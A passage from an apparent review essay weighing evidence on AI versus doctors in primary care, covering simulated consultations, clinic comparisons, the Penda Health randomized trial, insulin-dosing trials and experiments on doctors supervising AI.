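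The study also estimated that 83% of very-high-risk patients would reach their cholesterol target with AI alone, and 92% when a professor supervised the AI's draft. This is weak support for hybrid care, because the simulation covered only 12 patients and the difference amounts to about one person.

Liévin and colleagues tested more directly how much looking things up helps, using 600 multiple-choice questions about drugs. AMIE and six doctors answered them first from memory and then with access to official drug information. On the easier questions, the doctors improved from 47% to 67% and AMIE from 53% to 74%, so doctors with the information scored 14 points higher than AMIE without it. On the harder questions, the information helped less, and AMIE scored about nine or ten points higher than the doctors both with and without it. Even with the information, AMIE got only 58% of the harder questions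 right.

Closed-book tests resemble practice in many clinics more than they seem to. A doctor with a full waiting room rarely reads a 40-page guideline during a visit, and the American doctors whose patients received 54.9% of recommended care had reference books too. But this suggests that the doctors' problem is lack of time, and a good search tool might fix much of that without replacing anyone.

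### A commercial system and eight Polish doctors

Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more ordinary complaints in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*. The study appeared in September and came from A.I. Doctor Medical Assist, the Cyprus company that makes Doctorina, the patient-facing product being tested. Six of the nine authors work on Doctorina or are affiliated with it.

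Outside clinicians wrote case files for 150 fictional Polish patients, choosing common conditions in proportion to how often they appear in the national insurer's data. An LLM played each patient and revealed facts from the file only when asked. Eight doctors, three of them still in training, each handled 30 cases by typing, in one session of about six hours, or about 12 minutes per case. They couldn't consult references. Doctorina and four general-purpose LLMs handled all 150 cases.

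| | Correct main diagnosis | Treatment score (0–100) | Treatment poor or very poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 83.7 | 7.3% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 78.7% | 82.4 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 74.0% | 86.6 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 70.7% | 73.2 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 66.7% | 62.9 | 20.7% |
| Doctors | 57.0% | 61.2 | 26.3% |

When the reviewers also accepted any of the reasonable alternatives listed in the case file, the doctors' score rose from 57% to 85% and Doctorina's rose to 97%. In that additional 28% of cases, the doctor had named one of the alternatives, which is a less serious mistake if the doctor can order a test and see the patient again. The comparison also left out patients whose visit ends with a symptom and no diagnosis, as often happens in primary care. For both reasons, the 57% doesn't mean that these doctors would misdiagnose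 43% of their patients.

Several features of the study could have helped Doctorina. The reviewers could see whether each answer came from a doctor or the product. The company ran the product on all the cases four times, excluded two runs because they used a different branch of the software, and based its headline result on the remaining run with fewer technical failures. The product's lead over the doctors was nearly the same in the other eligible run, so this choice made little difference. Nkansah and colleagues also chose their main outcome after the fact.

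The results of the other four models are harder to dismiss, since the company had no reason to favor its competitors. These models received a one-line instruction, "Pretend you're a doctor and consult a patient," and still diagnosed more accurately than the doctors. Kimi K3's accuracy was so close to Doctorina's that the difference could be due to chance. The specialized product therefore added little to what a good general-purpose model can already do. Liévin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AMIE, whose additional components brought little or no improvement in simulated conversations once they ran it on a newer Gemini model.

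The results depended heavily on which model and which doctor were compared. Gemini's treatment plans scored barely higher than the doctors' plans. On the same 30 cases, Doctorina got two more diagnoses right than one doctor and 14 more than another.

A correct diagnosis also did not reliably come with a good plan for tests and treatment. In 23 cases Doctorina had the right diagnosis but a less than good plan for tests or treatment, and in 14 it had the wrong diagnosis but a good plan for both. This makes sense in primary care, where several diseases may call for the same first step, such as a blood test or a course of painkillers. Studies that report only diagnostic accuracy therefore leave out much of what matters to the patient.

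### Puzzles from a medical journal

The largest reported gaps between AI and doctors come from much rarer diseases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 paper from Microsoft, turned 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for expert discussion into interactive exercises. The AI or doctor starts with a short summary and must request each further finding or test, and a separate model reveals only what they request. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has an LLM simulate a panel of doctors who debate the diagnosis and choose the next test.

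In the 2025 version of the study, Microsoft's MAI-DxO solved 85.5% of the cases, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20%, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward 'Medical Superintelligence' in Healthcare*. *Science* published an updated study in October 2026, in which the system scored 83% and generalist doctors, who could consult reference materials, scored 36% (Fox News, *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test*, 2026). A Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), attributes much of the improvement to better underlying models and notes that specialists, who would normally treat such patients, did not take part.

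These results are weak evidence about ordinary practice, because a journal picks cases for being unusual. Suppose that 99 out of 100 people with a certain kind of cough have a passing infection and one has a rare lung disease. A doctor who always assumes an infection will be right 99% of the time in the clinic but score zero on a test of published cases, since no journal publishes the other 99. A system that is quick to suspect rare diseases would do better on the test but might order many needless scans in the clinic. The same problem applies to a study that tested OpenAI's o3 model on 377 cases from the same journal.

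AI has also outperformed doctors on more ordinary cases. Microsoft tested MAI-DxO on records of routine visits to an American emergency department, and IT之家 reports that it was 1.7 times as accurate as doctors. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes another study, from Harvard and a Boston hospital, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors on cases that included real emergency patients.

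But clinicians had already examined the Boston patients and written down what seemed important. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, a critique by hospital doctors and staff of the company Atman Labs. They add that the model was not significantly better than the doctors in the study at listing the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss.

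### Harmful advice, and what it leaves out

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much damage wrong answers could do, which an accuracy score doesn't show. Their updated results cover models from 2026. The 100 cases, in ten specialties from allergy to neurology, are based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists about their own patients, with details altered to protect privacy.

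For each case, three physicians rated about 40 possible actions on a scale from clearly harmful to essential. An AI made an error of commission if it recommended something harmful, such as an opioid for a simple bladder infection, and an error of omission if it left out something the patient needed, such as a critical test. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had given the action the most extreme rating.

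Wu and colleagues report results for 20 recent LLMs and four tools made for clinicians, which search the medical literature before answering. Following the systems' advice exactly could have led to severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the safest system and 24.6% with the most dangerous. The clinicians' tools had the lowest error rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

Omissions were also the more common fault in the audit of American doctors' records, and they are hard to catch. A patient might question a recommendation for an opioid, but has no way of noticing that the AI should have mentioned a blood test.

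The grading probably overstates the number of omissions. Wu and colleagues used software to compare each answer with the list of actions, and it often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counseling or follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might add without prompting. The figures also describe only potential harm, since no patient received the advice.

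Wu and colleagues respond to the worry about harm with Kohane's question, "Compared with what?" Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases. The worst model posed about two-thirds of that risk, and the best less than a tenth. This comparison is relevant to someone who can't get an appointment, but less relevant to the patients in these cases, because each already had a primary care doctor who had noticed the problem and asked for help.

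A better comparison is with what the same doctor would have done alone. Wu and colleagues had 101 American generalists write plans for six cases each, two with conventional references, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The doctors did better with AI than without it, but still scored below leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model.

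These cases were harder than most primary care cases, since the doctors had found them puzzling enough to consult a specialist. They also came with a written summary, so they didn't test whether an AI can get the facts from a patient. The models did worse when the researchers changed details that shouldn't have affected the advice, such as an irrelevant past illness. These changes affected the clinicians' tools less than they affected general-purpose LLMs.

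### Whether the doctors had a fair chance

Typing is a handicap for doctors, who are used to hearing and seeing their patients. The doctors in the first AMIE study had only two practice sessions with the chat program. AMIE's replies were also longer and better organized, which may have raised its ratings for empathy and helped the graders guess which was the AI.

Tu and colleagues defend their use of text chat by arguing that most people use LLMs this way and that it restricts the AI and the doctors equally. Liévin and colleagues add that video calls would have made it much harder to hide from the raters which was the AI. The experiments also resemble some real services, such as Care Connect, where patients begin by typing to an AI.

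The test in which AMIE diagnosed patients from the doctors' conversations is a better defense. If typing had stopped the doctors from getting the facts, AMIE should have done badly with their transcripts, and it didn't. Typing may still have distracted the doctors from thinking about the diagnosis. It probably hurt their ratings for bedside manner more than their diagnoses, and those ratings are the AMIE results that would carry over least well to a clinic.

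None of these studies let the doctor examine anyone, which put only the doctor at a disadvantage, since the AI couldn't have done an examination anyway. Tu and colleagues cite estimates that in some settings the patient's account alone is enough for 60% to 80% of diagnoses. The Polish cases also included vital signs and existing test results, which the program playing the patient could report. An AI talking to someone at home would often have to do without them. The results therefore apply best to remote care, where a human doctor can't examine the patient either. They don't show that AI would do better than a doctor in the same room as the patient.

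Scripted patients pose a harder problem because the chatbot has to ask for details they don't volunteer. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a 41-year-old woman who tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that it came on within seconds while she was lifting a suitcase, or that it was the worst pain of her life. Those details suggest bleeding around the brain. The chatbot doesn't ask about them, diagnoses a probable tension headache or migraine, and recommends routine follow-up.

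In a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, LLMs did very well when given a complete history. Removing 80% of the information should have made them much more cautious, but the share of cases they left undecided for lack of information rose only from 5% to 14%, and they didn't consider a wider range of diagnoses. A study with actors may not reveal this weakness, because an actor with a good script will usually supply the missing detail when asked a general question.

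Medical schools use actors to decide who is fit to become a doctor, but this only partly justifies testing AI the same way, because a student who passes the examination then spends years treating patients under supervision. A better defense is that AMIE still did well in some scenarios Liévin and colleagues wrote in which the patient didn't share everything truthfully. Google has since tried AMIE with clinic patients. Researchers could also test the problem directly by telling actors to hold back the one detail that signals danger unless someone asks about it specifically, then counting how often doctors and AI ask.

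## Studies with real patients: clinic comparisons and randomized trials

AI clearly outperformed doctors in most simulated consultations, but its advantage is smaller with real patients. Results in clinics range from a moderate lead for AI to no detectable difference, and the one large randomized trial did not show that patients ended up healthier. A clinician saw nearly all of the patients in these clinic studies and the trial, so they evaluated either hybrid care or how an AI's suggestions compared with the clinician's decisions.

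### 461 urgent care visits in Los Angeles

Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles, runs a virtual clinic with K Health, the company that developed the clinic's AI. A patient types a complaint into an app and answers follow-up questions from the AI, 25 on average over about five minutes. The AI combines the answers with the patient's medical record, ranks the possible diagnoses, and suggests prescriptions, tests and referrals. A doctor then sees the patient by video and decides what to do. The AI is a set of prediction models, not an LLM. K Health trained the models on records of telehealth visits and added rules from guidelines.

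Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) compared the AI's suggestions with the doctors' final decisions in 461 visits from June and July 2024 (*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*). The patients were adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. The AI and the doctor agreed on everything in 262 visits. Experienced physicians graded the AI's suggestions and the doctors' decisions in all 199 other visits and in a sample of 85 visits where the AI and the doctor had agreed. The researchers then weighted the grades to represent all 461 visits.

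| Grade | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI got the better grade in 20.8% of visits and the doctor in 11.3%, and they tied in the rest. About two-thirds of the AI's net lead came from urinary complaints, which made up a fifth of the visits. For those, the AI did better in 40.8% of visits and the doctor in 9.2%. For respiratory complaints, the most common kind, the AI did better in 15.9% and the doctor in 11.7%.

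Doctors mostly lost marks for omissions and shortcuts, such as treating a recurrent urinary infection without ordering a urine culture, prescribing antibiotics for a viral infection, or failing to send a patient with worsening symptoms for an in-person examination. The AI lost marks for sending young, healthy people with COVID-19 to the emergency department and for misjudging problems that a doctor could see on video, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye.

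Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite this study as evidence that AI can gather its own facts from real patients. The study does show this for common complaints, at least when the AI also has the medical record. But some patients told the doctor something different from what they had typed, for instance about whether they were short of breath, and doctors handled these changes better than the AI did.

The comparison also leaves out visits where the AI gave almost no advice. When it estimated a middling chance that a patient needed emergency care, it suggested only that the doctor consider an emergency referral. This happened in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records (21%). Holding back when unsure is sensible if a doctor sees every patient, as happened here, but an AI working alone would have to decide how to care for these patients. If all of those visits counted as less than optimal, the AI's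 score would fall from 77% to about 61%. The doctors' score might fall too, since nobody graded them on those visits either.

The graders knew which recommendations came from the AI, and some of them worked for K Health, which paid for the study. Shahriar raises both points in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* and also notes that in 114 of the 199 visits where the AI and the doctor differed, the first two graders were at least two grades apart on the AI's or the doctor's recommendations, so a third had to join. That is a lot of disagreement about how to treat simple complaints. UCSF CODEX's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* adds that the AI and the doctor can be counted as disagreeing even when both plans are reasonable.

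Some features of the study worked against the AI. It had to make its recommendations before the video call, whereas the graders read a transcript of the call. The doctors may also have improved their own decisions by reading the AI's advice, though they had to scroll down to find it and nobody recorded whether they did.

The grading standard may have helped the AI more than any of this hurt it, because optimal care had to follow guidelines and K Health had built guideline rules into the system. The grades are also process measures, and Zeltzer and colleagues had no data on how the patients fared.

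### Why agreement in 102,059 visits is not accuracy

An earlier study of K Health's system, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care* (2023), covered 102,059 virtual visits from October 2022 to January 2023. The clinician's final diagnosis was on the AI's list of possible diagnoses in 84.2% of visits and at the top in 60.9%.

These figures measure agreement between the AI and the clinicians, which would equal accuracy only if the clinicians were always right. The record audits show that they aren't. Suppose a patient has pneumonia. If both the AI and the clinician diagnose bronchitis, the visit counts as a success for the AI. If the AI diagnoses pneumonia and the clinician settles on bronchitis, the visit counts as a failure.

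The clinicians had also read the AI's list before they settled on a diagnosis, which can make agreement more likely. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, an experiment from 2021, 70.2% of the diagnoses by doctors who saw an AI's list matched it, compared with 55.1% for doctors who hadn't seen it. Even when the AI was wrong, 56% of the diagnoses by doctors who saw the list came from it.

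Kueper (2023), in *Complexities and Questions Toward Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic Support*, an editorial about the K Health study, notes that the 84.2% figure leaves out 9,946 people whose clinician recorded only a nonspecific diagnosis and 5,790 who received more than one diagnosis. Both are ordinary results of a primary care visit. Eight common diagnoses made up 69% of the remaining visits. For 31 of 71 less common diagnoses, the AI's list included the clinician's diagnosis less than three-quarters of the time, and for 12 it never did.

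The researchers also had blinded reviewers diagnose some of the cases, which is a better test. The reviewers agreed with one another in only 58.2% of cases. When they did agree, their diagnosis was always on the AI's list, according to *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026). This is a good result for the AI, although the cases they agreed on were probably easier. Ba Srada and colleagues rated both K Health studies at high risk of bias, partly because of the company's involvement.

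The people who never reached a clinician might be more informative about AI as a provider, because in effect they received AI advice with no doctor involved. Of the 586,819 people who started the AI interview, 372,910 finished it, saw the AI's list of possible conditions and chose not to get a clinician's diagnosis. They were about three-quarters of everyone who completed the interview. Many probably had a cold and rightly stayed home, but others may have gone to a different clinic or ignored something serious. Kueper asks what happened to them, but the study did not follow them up.

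### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Researchers have now tested Google's AMIE with real patients as well as actors. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, recruited 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a large primary care practice in Boston. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient had a typed conversation with AMIE, which asked about the complaint and then presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests and treatment, which the researchers withheld from both patient and doctor so it could later be compared with the doctor's plan.

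A physician watched every conversation live on a shared screen and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE might cause harm, or if the patient asked. No physician had to stop a conversation, but supervisors spoke to patients three times, once to ask further questions to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had referred to a past operation as a future one.

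Having no safety stops in 100 conversations is reassuring but doesn't establish a very low risk. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, 100 in a row would still pass without a stop about one time in 20. The patients were also low-risk, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, lacked a computer or did not have English as their main language. No patient in the study needed to go straight to an emergency department, so it couldn't test whether AMIE would send such a patient there.

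Two other patients had to leave the study during the conversation because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their chart, one about pregnancy and the other about mental health. McCormick, the family doctor, describes noticing such hidden concerns as part of his job. These two patients revealed theirs to an AI, but the study can't show how many others had concerns they didn't mention.

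Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors read the patients' charts and decided on a final diagnosis for each of the 98 who had attended. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis for 90% of them, placed it in the top three for 75%, and ranked it first for 56%. No test had confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98, so the reviewers relied on the judgment of a clinician who had usually been sent AMIE's list and may have been influenced by it. The K Health study had a similar problem, but it is less serious here because AMIE's accuracy was also high among the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

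Physicians then rated the diagnoses and plans from AMIE and the doctors without being told which were AMIE's. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The study had only 98 patients, so it could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

The doctors could examine patients, read their records and consult AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the typed conversation. AMIE did well to come close under those conditions. But a doctor who has seen the patient and read an AI's notes is providing hybrid care, so the study didn't compare AMIE with doctors working alone. It suggests that AMIE's clear lead in simulated consultations came partly from restricting the doctors to typing.

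Every patient in the study talked to AMIE, so there was no control group to show whether the conversation improved care. In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript. Doctors who had read it thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of cases, but this doesn't mean the changes helped.

Real patients also rated AMIE's manner lower than actors had in earlier studies. They found it polite and easy to talk to, but fewer than half felt it was honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential.

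### AI Consult in Nairobi

The best evidence on outcomes comes from Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers provide most of the care, seeing patients on their own after three years of medical training and a year's internship.

Penda's software, AI Consult, has an LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o, check the clinical officer's notes during the visit, but the officer makes every decision. The check runs whenever the officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and the software displays the result as a traffic light. Green means no concern, yellow means advice that the officer can open or ignore, and red means a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

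Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics after Penda gave the tool to half of its clinicians. Independent physicians reviewed visit records for errors in care. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors and 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits.

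These figures imply that the physician reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of the visits without the tool and a treatment error in more than half. Those rates are many times higher than the rates in the American and English audits. Care in Nairobi may be worse, but the reviewers probably also counted smaller faults.

The reviewers judged the visits from the clinicians' notes, so the tool could appear to reduce errors just by prompting clinicians to write fuller notes, even if they treated patients no differently. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and most of the rest for Penda.

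The share of visits in which clinicians' first entries triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that they learned from the tool to avoid some errors before it pointed them out.

### The randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool in a randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which group the patients were in phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit.

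The main outcome was treatment failure within those 14 days, defined as coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Family physicians who didn't know the patient's group judged each reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients analyzed in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). These raw figures give an odds ratio of about 1.08, or slightly higher odds of failure with AI, but the main analysis gave an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, or 23% lower odds with AI.

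Both calculations can be correct because the researchers randomized officers, not patients, and the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without it, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If most of the AI group's patients were at clinics where treatment fails more often, perhaps because people there are sicker, the AI group can have more failures overall even if the tool helps at every clinic. An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

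| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

In this example, AI reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with AI because most of the AI group comes from the clinic with sicker patients. The trial's adjusted analysis accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, since one officer with unusually many failures could otherwise distort a group's total.

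The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored AI. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each clinic had few failures and the statistical model pulls the clinics' estimates toward their average.

The trial's data are compatible with AI changing the odds of treatment failure by anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.55 to 1.08). The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial neither showed a benefit nor ruled one out. It makes a large harm to short-term outcomes unlikely, but it was too small to detect rare harms. Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or were hospitalized.

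Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from a tool that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The paper gives a similar figure, over 100,000, for detecting modest changes in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. Confirming a 23% reduction in treatment failure would take fewer patients, probably 40,000 to 50,000 under the trial's own assumptions. That number is about five times the size of the trial but not much more than the number of visits in Penda's earlier study.

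### Better notes, unchanged prescribing

Family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 of the trial's visits and gave higher ratings to those written with AI. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But officers in the AI group could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be the AI's own writing. A good plan in the notes also helps the patient only if the officer carries it out.

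The trial also measured specific decisions, and most of these did not improve.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feverish patients who got antibiotics | 76% | 79% |
| Feverish patients for whom the antibiotic decision was correct | 42% | 46% |
| Malaria drugs prescribed without a positive test | 20% | 24% |
| Patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure who started treatment | 17% | 24% |
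| Patients at risk of diabetes who had a test for it | 5.1% | 5.8% |

All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and some groups were tiny. Only 59 patients in the whole trial received malaria drugs. But the figures for antibiotics and diabetes tests show that large gaps in care remained even with a tool designed to catch errors. The researchers suggest that prescribing antibiotics for fever is a deeply ingrained habit.

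Spending on antibiotics did fall, by about 15 cents per patient, perhaps because officers chose cheaper drugs. Running the LLM cost four cents per patient. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied.

This is partly because the officers often didn't follow the AI's advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings, the most serious kind, and judged the advice in 918 of them to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's choice of how far to follow it was justified in only 284 cases. Clinicians may override good advice out of distrust, haste or habit, and the trial doesn't show which mattered most.

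The panel also judged 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice to be somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate, and in an autonomous system nobody could have rejected them.

### Whether better process leads to better outcomes

Ranji cites this trial as an example of better process without better outcomes. He wants studies that compare AI with clinicians on patients' health, their experience of care, safety and unintended effects. His summary that AI did not affect treatment failure is slightly too strong, given the confidence interval. His main point still holds, because the notes clearly improved, while any improvement in patients' health was too small to confirm in a trial of over 9,000 people.

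One reason is that most patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and treatment succeeded for 98% of those seen without AI, so perfect care could have prevented at most 20 failures per 1,000 patients.

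This makes short-term outcomes a poor test of AI. If a future trial replaced clinicians with AI and found the same rate of treatment failure after two weeks, this would be weak evidence that the AI was as good as the clinicians, because a careless provider might get nearly the same result.

One reply to Ranji is that 14 days was too short. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. If she had missed it, the cold would probably have cleared up within two weeks and the visit would have counted as a success.

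This is a strong argument for longer trials, but it is weaker for chronic disease. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later, so a 14-day trial could not have detected that benefit. However, officers with AI were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treatment for it, so following the same patients for ten years would probably not have revealed a benefit either.

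GPT-4o is old, and a newer model would probably catch problems that it missed. Agweyu and colleagues also expect newer models to do better, and they describe their result as a benchmark for its time. But better advice alone wouldn't solve the problem that officers often don't fully follow it. They fully followed only a fifth of the advice in the red warnings, even though the panel approved of 92% of it.

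Penda's clinics may also have had less room to improve than most. Before they introduced the LLM, a program that used simple decision trees and no AI, along with other efforts to improve quality, had raised their adherence to guidelines from about 40% to over 90% within a year. This improvement also suggests that clinics can fix many departures from guidelines with much simpler software than an AI doctor.

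The most important reply is that the trial tested AI as an assistant, not as a replacement. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues that clinicians limit how well good AI performs, which is consistent with the officers' poor adherence to the warnings. More patients might have recovered if the officers had followed all the advice.

But the trial can't show that AI would have done better alone. AI Consult never spoke to a patient. It worked from the notes of a clinician who had questioned and examined the patient, and it advised changes to the clinician's plan. A trial of AI as the provider would have to let it gather the facts and choose the treatment itself.

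### Trials of AI that sets insulin doses

A few small trials have come closer to this for the narrow task of adjusting insulin. People with type 2 diabetes who start on long-acting insulin usually raise the dose in steps according to their blood sugar, which can take months if each step requires an appointment. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 32 adults to use a voice assistant at home or receive standard care.

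Patients with the voice assistant reached their best insulin dose after a median of 15 days, while more than half of those in standard care still hadn't reached it after 56 days. Patients with the assistant also took their insulin as directed more often (83% compared with 50%).

The effect is large, the outcome matters to patients, and Wachter expects AI to take over chronic disease management first. But 32 people are too few to show how often such a system would cause dangerously low blood sugar. The assistant was also compared with standard care, in which patients have much less frequent contact. A nurse who called as often as the assistant checked in might have done as well, though few clinics could afford one.

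*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes another small trial, in which average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L in 16 hospital patients whose insulin doses an AI helped to set. The trial had no control group, and blood sugar often improves in the hospital anyway.

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomized trials, describes one with a less favorable result. Adults with type 1 diabetes spent 12 weeks using an AI calculator that adapted its mealtime doses to them and another 12 using an ordinary calculator. Among the 33 people analyzed, the AI did not improve blood sugar control. They accepted 79% of the AI's recommended doses and 94% of the ordinary calculator's, which may be why the AI didn't help. Even when no doctor is involved in the decision,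 patients can override the AI because they have to inject the dose themselves.

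## Experiments on doctors supervising AI

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues that keeping a human to correct an AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance," at least for tasks where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments in which people saw an AI's advice and then made their own decision. Supervision might still improve safety when the AI is better than doctors at diagnosis, if the doctor caught some of its errors and introduced few new ones.

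### Pooled experiments

The essay relies mainly on a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To average results from very different tasks, the researchers converted each difference in performance to Hedges' g, which is expressed in standard deviations.

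Overall, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one of the pooled experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a supervising doctor's value depends on recognizing which of the AI's answers are wrong, and a doctor who is less accurate overall may also be poor at this.

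The results don't transfer easily to primary care. According to Medical Economics, at least 20 of the 106 experiments were in medicine. Many of the others tested students or people doing paid online tasks. About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, whereas a patient with fatigue could have any of dozens of conditions. In the few tasks where people produced something open-ended, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though this could be chance. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a human made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task.

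The meta-analysis also predates most research on LLMs. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with small human checks. Still, the result is similar to the earlier one, which suggests that newer AI has not removed the problem. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work was the reason.

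A 2025 review by Liu and colleagues is closer to the question, since all of its 52 studies were clinical. Medical Economics quotes its conclusion that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. This is weaker than the essay's claim, because a team that only equals the AI wastes the doctor's time but doesn't harm the patient. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that the review also found teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the work passed from one to the other.

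### Fifty doctors and GPT-4

The best-known medical experiment, now mainly of historical interest, is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the answers. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

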